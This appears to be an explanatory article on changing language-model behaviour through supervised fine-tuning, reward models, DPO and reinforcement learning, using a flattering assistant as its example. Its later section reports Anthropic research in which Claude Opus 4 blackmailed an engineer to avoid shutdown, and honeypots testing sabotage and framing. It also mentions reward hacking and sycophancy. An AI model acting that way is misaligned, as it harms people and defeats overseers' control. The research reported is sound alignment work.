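# Changing a language model's behaviour: supervised fine-tuning, reward models, task-specific evaluators and retraining

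## How a model is trained and the three ways to specify a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer who wants a lasting change in behaviour, rather than a different answer to one prompt, therefore usually trains the model further. The developer then has to decide how to describe the wanted behaviour to the training procedure and at what stage of training to intervene.

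An assistant may agree with its users' mistaken claims. For example, a user writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which it does not, and asks how to break the habit before the damage sets in. The assistant confirms the danger and offers tips. Its developer wants it to correct the claim before offering tips, without starting to dispute true claims.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer trains the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code, producing a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why such a simple task teaches the model so much. Continuing "What is 347 × 28?" correctly requires a procedure for multiplication, and continuing a story requires some model of what its characters believe and want. A base model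 therefore has knowledge and some ability to reason, and it can write in the voices of many characters. It has no particular tendency to help anyone. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam. The same model sometimes produced the claim that knuckle cracking leads to arthritis, a misconception common among the people whose writing it had learned to predict.

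Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, that mixes general text with specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi followed 22 trillion tokens of general pretraining with 4 trillion that included more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data, then used a final trillion to extend the amount of text the model can take in at once to 256,000 tokens. Midtraining strengthens particular skills and prepares the model for post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) distinguishes it from continued pretraining, which trains a base model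 on documents from a new domain without trying to preserve the original mixture of data or the internal state of the training algorithm.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023. The data now consist of prompts, each paired with a response to copy, a judgement between responses, or a way of checking the answer. Marks and Lindsey's group describe the effect as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Xiaomi's engineers similarly describe their own first post-training step as activating capabilities that the model had already gained in pretraining.

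The proportions are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models whose data the Allen Institute for AI released for every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, plus 50 billion of long documents for the smaller of the two models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data.

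### What a model cannot do and what it usually does not do

Before choosing a method, the developer needs to find out whether the agreeable assistant lacks a fact or has it but fails to use it when a user asserts the opposite. The developer can check by asking a neutral question several times, such as "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" If the assistant answers no, it has the fact. If it answers yes every time, it lacks the fact, and rewarding it for contradicting users will not reliably supply it.

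A language model can have abilities that it doesn't readily use. GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but only with careful prompting. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that a fine-tuned version did these things when simply asked, although such instructions were very rare in the fine-tuning data. Conversely, CSET points out that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove the underlying capability, and that further fine-tuning can make it accessible again.

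Li and Liu (2026), in the position paper *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define terms for this distinction. A language model assigns some probability to almost any string of tokens, so they ask whether it can produce an answer within a realistic budget of attempts and computation, rather than whether the answer is possible at all. Some behaviours are common under ordinary sampling, some are rare but appear after many samples, and some require a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not reliably complete. Elicitation is training that makes a behaviour already reachable within the budget more frequent, and creation is training that brings an unreachable behaviour within reach. The border between them depends on the model, the sampling method and the budget, and Li and Liu offer no single way to measure it.

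The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that fails on the first attempt but succeeds within the next few hundred has the ability in some form. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and those that score well become more likely. The trained models' correct lines of reasoning were all present in the base models, which could also solve some problems that the trained models no longer could. This finding applies to the standard procedure of early 2025 and does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limitation to sampling, because a problem that the model never solves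 yields no successful attempt to reinforce. Training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can expand the range of problems the model can solve.

Habits should also be scored differently from abilities. More ability at arithmetic never makes the answers worse, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models a propensity as having a range of suitable values with an upper and a lower bound. An assistant can agree with users too little as well as too much, and one that disputes everything would still pass a test made up only of false claims.

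### Writing the answer, recognising it, or stating a test

A developer can specify a behaviour in three ways, which differ in what somebody has to supply.

The most direct way is to write the right answer. For the knuckle case, the developer assembles prompts containing mistaken claims and pairs each with a response that politely corrects the claim and then helps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce those responses. The writer may be a person or another model, but must be able to produce the behaviour at the quality wanted. Xiaomi used millions of examples whose responses came from its own specialised models. Standard supervised fine-tuning shows the model only what to do, so the developer cannot mark an especially bad response as one to avoid.

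A good answer is often easier to recognise than to write. In that case, the developer collects comparisons, each consisting of two or more responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better. A reward model learns from these judgements to score any new response, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score higher. Ranking responses is simpler and cheaper than writing them, as CSET observes, but the reward model is limited by the judgement of whoever ranks them. Ouyang's team found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A labeller who also believes the story about arthritis will prefer the response that agrees with it, and the reward model will learn that preference.

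The third way to specify a behaviour is to state a test that an answer must pass. Sometimes a program can run the test. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs, which a few lines of code can check. For qualities that code cannot check, a second model can apply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A rubric might require the response to state that knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis or, for a different set of prompts, to accept a true claim. The developer doesn't have to write any example answers, but must say in advance what counts as passing. A program or model that scores answers this way for one kind of task is called a task-specific evaluator.

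After choosing how to specify a behaviour, a developer must still decide which stage of training to change and which weights to update. Written examples normally belong to post-training, but Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining as well, and they also ran reinforcement learning directly on their base model. The same thousand corrected responses can be used to adjust every weight in the model, or to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Asking only whether to use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is therefore too coarse. Li and Liu also argue that a comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning means little until one knows where the demonstrations came from, since demonstrations from a stronger model can contain behaviour that the trained model would never have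 found alone.

### Policies, rollouts and distance from the starting model

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response or sequence of actions that the policy produces during training. Data are on-policy when they come from the policy's own current outputs and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a human writer, another model or a much older version of the same model. A model that learns only from flawless answers written by others gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for not training its final model on responses written by other models.

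Developers also need a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a set of course slides, writes it as an average:

KL(P ‖ Q) = average, over outputs drawn from P, of [log P(output) − log Q(output)]

The divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions match and grows as P favours outputs that Q makes unlikely. Suppose the starting model corrects the knuckle claim in 10% of its responses and agrees in 90%, and the trained model does each half the time. The divergence of the trained model from the starting one is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. Swapping the two models gives about 0.37, so the result depends on which model supplies the samples.

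The objective common to much of the reinforcement learning in this field combines the score with that distance:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the policy π produces. The score r(x, y) comes from a reward model or a task-specific evaluator, and E denotes the average over prompts and responses. The reference π₀ is the starting model, kept frozen. β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀ but leaves it less room to increase the reward.

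This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives, as do Li and Liu. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If a correction earns a reward of 1 and agreement earns 0, and the starting model again corrects the user 10% of the time, the best policy corrects the user 23% of the time with β at 1, 45% with β at 0.5, and almost always with β at 0.1. But if the starting model corrected the user only once in a million responses, even a β of 0.1 would raise the rate to just 2%. Real training would probably not get that far, since a few dozen rollouts per prompt would almost never include a correction to reward.

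Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model, because a policy that pursues a reward model's score too hard starts to exploit the model's errors. Tests that a program can check are less open to this, and developers have reduced the penalty as such tests have become more common. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, omit it. Lambert's own group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward in a model that works at a computer terminal, and the group set β to zero.

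### From three steps to many specialists

Most published recipes combine several kinds of specification. InstructGPT, which Ouyang's team at OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022, set the pattern. About 40 contractors helped supply the data. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings of four to nine responses at a time, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model on a further 31,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. The team listed several remaining faults, including a failure to notice when an instruction rests on a false premise, an early form of the knuckle problem.

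Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, kept the demonstrations and comparisons and added tests. It used the comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The final stage was reinforcement learning, which gave a reward only when a program verified the answer. In the version with 8 billion weights, the average score over the team's development benchmarks rose from 60.6 after supervised fine-tuning to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after the final stage. The last gain was small because the final stage mostly improved the skills that the program checked. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score from 84.3 to 87.6.

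In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made tests central to training. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand and rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format. The model produced 16 rollouts for each question. Its first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was light (β = 0.001), and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps so that the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point.

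R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and its answers were hard to read. For R1, the model meant for general use, DeepSeek therefore brought back the other ways of specifying behaviour. The team first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning. Next, it had the model generate many responses, kept the good ones for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. It used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its designers did not intend.

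| Recipe | Written answers | Comparisons | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | about 13,000 prompts | 33,000 prompts with ranked responses | none |
| Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues | 939,344 prompts | 354,192 preference pairs | mathematics; checkable instructions |
| R1, *DeepSeek-R1* | thousands at first, a larger set later | 66,000 pairs for helpfulness | mathematics, code and logic |

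Some newer recipes train several specialist models and merge them into one. Xiaomi's engineers reported a see-saw, in which training one skill made others worse. For MiMo-V2-Flash, they gave the model general supervised fine-tuning, then trained separate specialists for work such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. They merged these by on-policy distillation, in which the specialists score the final model's own outputs token by token. Solar Open 2 combines twelve specialists in this way. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, but adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the method. With such a pipeline, the developer of the agreeable assistant could correct the behaviour at more points, whether in the shared fine-tuning, one specialist or the merge. During the merge, a specialist that still flatters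 users could teach the final model to flatter them again.

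## Supervised fine-tuning on written examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the agreeable assistant's developer supplies the corrected responses. For each token in a response, the model receives the prompt and the preceding tokens of that response, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that token more probable.

### The loss on one token

Training reduces a number called the cross-entropy loss. For one response, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write it as:

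loss = −Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the written response, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose the user has said that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, and the written response begins with "Actually". The model assigns "Actually" a probability of 0.02 and "Yes" a probability of 0.90. The loss on this token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Later in the response, where the model assigns the writer's token a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.1.

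Surprising tokens also change the model most. The network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The push on each score equals the target minus the model's probability, where the target is 1 for the writer's token and 0 for every other token. Training therefore pushes the score of "Actually" up with a strength of 0.98 and the score of "Yes" down with a strength of 0.90. If the model had given the writer's token a probability of 90%, the upward push would be only 0.10. A single step of size one on the scores would raise the probability of "Actually" from 2% to about 11%. Real training takes smaller steps and changes the weights instead of the scores. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a correction about knuckles can also change its answers about vaccines or invoices.

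### New behaviour and copied habits

In supervised fine-tuning, a writer supplies the wanted response, even a very unlikely one, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the model producing it. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as acting like reinforcement learning with a reward of one divided by the response's probability, which exactly makes up for how rarely the model would have produced that response.

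Their experiment with a new format shows the effect. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 70,000 mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1, each with a long passage of reasoning between special markers before the answer. Before training, the model was very unlikely to write this way. Two passes of standard supervised fine-tuning taught it the format and raised its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 43.7% to 52.4%. They also tried DFT, a variant that multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, so unlikely tokens have little effect on training. The model did not learn the format with DFT, and its accuracy fell to 38.1%.

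The model learns the writer's style through the same mechanism. The loss treats the writer's token as the only correct one, even where "That's a common myth" would have served as well as "Actually". It therefore trains the model on the writer's openings, length and layout as well as the fact about arthritis. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was too vague. Each example was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

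The researchers then searched their data for overused patterns. More than a fifth of the responses opened by validating the user's feelings, and more than a fifth with a verdict on the user's premise. When the researchers removed the examples with validating openings and retrained the model, such openings fell from 26% to 20% of its responses, while its score for confirming users' delusions hardly changed. A developer who tracked only that score would have missed the validating openings. In the knuckle case, a set of examples that all begin with a correction could produce an assistant that corrects true claims too, so the set also needs examples in which the user is right.

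### Changing the weight of each token

A token may be improbable because it carries the lesson or because the writer chose an odd phrase, and the standard loss pushes equally hard in both cases. Several recent methods give tokens different weights. InfoSFT, the method of Sabbaghi's team, concentrates on tokens of middling probability. If q is the model's probability for the writer's token, the weight is:

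weight = q × max(0, ln(0.93/0.07) − ln(q/(1 − q)))

The constant 0.93 is roughly the model's average confidence in the tokens of its own correct answers. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.29, "Actually", with a probability of 0.02, gets 0.13, and a token with a probability of 0.95 gets zero. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B scored 52.8% on the MATH500 test before training. After training on 100,000 mathematical solutions, it scored 69.7% with InfoSFT and 53.4% with the standard loss. But InfoSFT did worse than the standard loss on the unfamiliar reasoning format. One pass of standard training followed by one of InfoSFT gave the best results on AIME.

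The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that probability alone is a poor guide to which surprising tokens matter, because a hard reasoning step and a noisy token can both have low probability. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to distinguish them using a frozen copy of the starting model that receives extra information, such as the correct outcome. The method gives more weight to tokens that help predict that outcome. These methods have mostly been tested on mathematics and code, so their value for a habit such as flattery is still uncertain.

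### Errors that compound over long tasks

An agent repairing a program may take hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, then the agent completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to find the task length at which the probability of success falls to one half. That length is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

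Imitation makes this worse, because flawless demonstrations give a model no practice in recovering from mistakes. After one mistake, the model is in a situation the examples never covered, so it is more likely to make another. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) applies to language model agents the classical worst-case bound, in which the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem appears milder when a system chooses among discrete actions, as a language model does with tokens. The paper cites work suggesting that a different loss may remove the dependence on length.

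Measurements fit neither the simple formula nor the worst case exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models did not resist this effect, but models that reasoned before answering did. In *h1* (2025), a model solved 82.8% of single school mathematics problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%.

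One remedy is to collect corrections for situations where the trained model goes wrong. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a way to do this for robots, called data aggregation or DAgger. The trained system acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the developer adds these examples to the training data and retrains the system. In the student-centred method for language agents, a teacher model corrects only the wrong step, and the student then continues. For the agreeable assistant, the developer could sample conversations in which it has already conceded that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and write replies that retract the concession.

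### Making examples by rejection sampling

Developers rarely write thousands of responses by hand. In rejection sampling, they draw responses from a model, discard those that fail a check, and fine-tune on the rest. The check may be a program, a reward model or another model given instructions. Developers can also steer the responses as they sample them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For each value, they generated 5,000 prompts, sampled responses steered towards the value, and kept those that fitted it. Fine-tuning on these responses consistently moved models towards the chosen value.

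Without steering, rejection sampling gives a weak training signal. Training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own outputs doesn't change it on average, because the updates from different responses cancel out, so any consistent change has to come from the filter. If a model already behaves well in 78% of its responses and the developer keeps only those, the KL divergence of the kept responses from the model's own output is −ln 0.78, or about 0.25. Short of memorising particular transcripts, training can lower the average loss on a whole response by at most that amount, whereas the loss on the single word "Actually" could have fallen by 3.9.

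Filters also miss problems they aren't designed to detect. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use. The tuned models leaked confidential information more often in a later test, and filtering harmful actions out of the records made no meaningful difference.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes fine-tuning a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data, with responses written by different models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the trained model often doubted that the year was really 2026, as other Gemini models do. Dropping the 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date barely reduced the doubt. Keeping those prompts but using responses from the models that had written the original Olmo data removed it. If a prompt is simply dropped,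 the model falls back on habits it picked up elsewhere because it has no good response to learn from.

### Refused temptations and difficult advice

Anthropic found that filtering had limits when it tried to stop Claude from doing harm in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. The company attributed this mostly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and included no tool use.

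The longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. The team measured how often the model misbehaved in honeypots, which are test scenarios designed to draw out harmful behaviour. There were three kinds, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the experimental fine-tuning, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

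The team began with training data very close to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers sampled responses and used a prompted model judge to remove those in which the assistant acted unethically. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens) reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, even though the assistant refused to act unethically in every one. Choosing transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used in reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The judge's prompt could specify the action to exclude, but Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at judging how an assistant should act in such situations.

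Next, the team changed how the assistant refused. While sampling, they added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that sets out an assistant's role before the conversation starts, and deleted the instruction before training. The best version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI, admits uncertainty, acts openly within established rules and leaves final decisions to people. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The team repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the gain. Enlarging the set to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

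Two published transcripts show the contrast. Without the added instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats considers sabotaging a careless rival system. It dwells on the rival's failures and its own goals, then declines to sabotage it in a couple of sentences. With the instruction, an assistant tempted to falsify performance data explains why that would be deceptive. It decides to finish its work, document the problem, and object to the unfair measure through proper channels.

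The more thoughtful refusals may have had a larger effect because their loss was higher. They depended on an instruction that was removed for training, so the model assigned many of their tokens a low probability. Sonnet 4 already produced plain refusals often, so training on them had little to change. Kutasov and colleagues emphasise content instead, arguing that examples work better when the assistant shows admirable reasons for its actions. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not separate them.

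In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant, which uses no tools. In these "difficult advice" conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks what to do. For example, a user responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity wants to let automatic defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests faster approval and separate rules for reversible measures. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result from the honeypot dataset, which was 28 times larger.

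Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data in stages. It drafted a scenario and prompt from a principle in the constitution, revised the prompt, and answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. Another instance, shown the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrote the answer. Without the prompt revision, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite of the responses, it was 19%, almost as bad as with no training. That version still had varied prompts, an instruction during sampling and a subject far from the test, so distance from the test did little without good responses.

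On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct, the model trained on advice with good responses also did better overall than the models trained on either the small or the large honeypot set. The later Claude models do not show the effect of the advice data alone, because Anthropic combined it with training on documents about the constitution and with more varied reinforcement learning.

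### Reasons, writers and variety

Rewriting a response can change its reasons, tone and length all at once. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the reason in a small outside test, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths answers with the final result in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. After training on the examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training response also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%.

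Their control makes the result harder to interpret. A neutral sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5%. Other filler sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation. Stating the rule worked best, but much of the improvement did not require a reason. The researchers also trained a slightly newer model to show concern for animals. Training on responses that based their advice on the animals' welfare had a stronger effect than training on responses with similar advice and ordinary practical reasons. This second experiment is closer to Anthropic's case and supports the view that the reason matters.

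The results also depend on which model does the rewriting. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 instilled concern for animals more strongly than rewrites by the student model itself, but they also did more to reduce the student's ability to answer science questions. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash also supports Anthropic's emphasis on rewriting. Its team fine-tuned the model on single-turn advice conversations, and the intended traits persisted in longer conversations and in tasks with tools. Critique and rewriting seemed to be the most important stage, and the team advises developers on a tight budget to save their best model for it.

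For the agreeable assistant, these results favour a small set of carefully rewritten responses over a large set of filtered ones. The responses should explain why the truth about knuckles helps a worried user more than agreement does. The prompts should cover much more than medical myths. One might come from a user who asks how to tell a friend that her business plan relies on a wrong figure. Some tests should involve a user who keeps insisting, because an assistant that gives way under pressure may still do well in a single exchange.

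### When to train on the exact failure

Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak (a trick in the prompt that gets a model past its safety training). If the developer knows the trick and wants only to block it, examples of that trick are the right data. Narrow training also suits teaching a required format or correcting a single false belief.

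Honeypots were different because each represented a much broader failure. Training on close copies of them lowered the misbehaviour rate on the honeypots but did not improve results on the wider automated assessment, and it made the honeypots less useful for detecting any remaining misbehaviour. Among Anthropic's released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on such copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Haiku 4.5's perfect score on the original test is weaker evidence of good conduct than the same score from later models.

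Anthropic ran most of these experiments with supervised fine-tuning because it let the team try many versions of a dataset quickly. Each new version requires only new text and another training run, without designing a reward or generating rollouts during training. The team later used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, and saw similar effects. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared finished Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found them very similar on most safety tests. For Gemini, at least, a developer can therefore learn a good deal about the finished assistant before reinforcement learning begins.

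## Reward models trained on comparisons

Comparisons suit behaviour that people recognise but cannot reliably write or reduce to a test, such as tone. The agreeable assistant should correct a worried user without talking down to them. Few people could write a thousand replies that do this, or list the conditions such a reply must meet, but most could read two replies and say which is kinder. Comparisons are a poor way to settle whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, because labellers may share the misconception that it does. The developer can instead write down the fact and check whether a response contains it.

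### From ranked responses to a score

The developer usually starts with a model that has had some supervised fine-tuning, samples two or more responses to each prompt, and asks a labeller to choose between them. A pair carries information about a behaviour only if its two responses differ in that behaviour. If the assistant corrects the user in 10% of its responses, 18% of random pairs contain one correction and one agreement. Sampling nine responses to the same prompt raises the chance of getting at least one of each to 61%.

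For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank up to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this and saved computation, since the model had to process each response only once.

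A language model can also choose between the responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write the principles and a model uses them to decide which response is better. This removes most of the labelling cost, but if the judging model favours flattering responses, the reward model will learn to favour them too.

The reward model is itself a language model, with the layer that produces token probabilities replaced by one that produces a single number. InstructGPT's had 6 billion weights, because training was sometimes unstable with 175 billion. To connect the scores to the labellers' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

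P(labeller chooses response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If a gentle correction scores 1.2 and a blunt one 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller chooses the gentle one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller picks the gentle reply and 1.31 if they pick the blunt one. Training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27 after a gentle choice and towards each other with a strength of 0.73 after a blunt one. If labellers choose the gentle reply 73% of the time, these pushes cancel on average and the gap stays at 1.

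The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 means little on its own. Ouyang's team shifted its scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To test how well a reward model could predict their choices, the team divided them into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller would have. Higher accuracy may have been possible, since a model that always sided with the majority could have scored anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on how the disagreements were spread across the pairs.

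### Choosing and training with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. No weights change, but each answer costs n times as much to generate. An assistant that corrects the user 10% of the time will produce at least one correction in 16 attempts with a probability of 81%. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is at most:

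KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for 16 responses and only 5.9 for 1,000, because the method selects among responses that the starting model already writes.

Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the weights, so the assistant needs only one attempt. Ouyang's team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. PPO then subtracts the score predicted by another network, the value function, to get the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response did than expected. For each token, PPO also computes a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. Training maximises:

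min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function keeps the ratio between two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a response that opens with "Actually" does better than expected. Raising that word's probability from 2% to 2.4% increases the objective, but raising it further doesn't increase the objective any more until the policy has generated new responses. Clipping lets a developer update the policy several times on one batch of rollouts without moving it far from the model that generated them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used successor, drops the value function and compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt.

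### Direct preference optimisation

PPO requires the developer to run several large models at once and to generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the reward model and the rollouts. They turned around the exact solution of the standard objective, which gives the best policy for a known reward, to recover the reward from the change in probability:

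r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very expensive to compute, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss becomes:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here σ is the same function that turned a difference of 1 into 73%. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Tülu 3 used for its comparisons. The developer needs only the pairs, the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. Each step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence. In tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO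 at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

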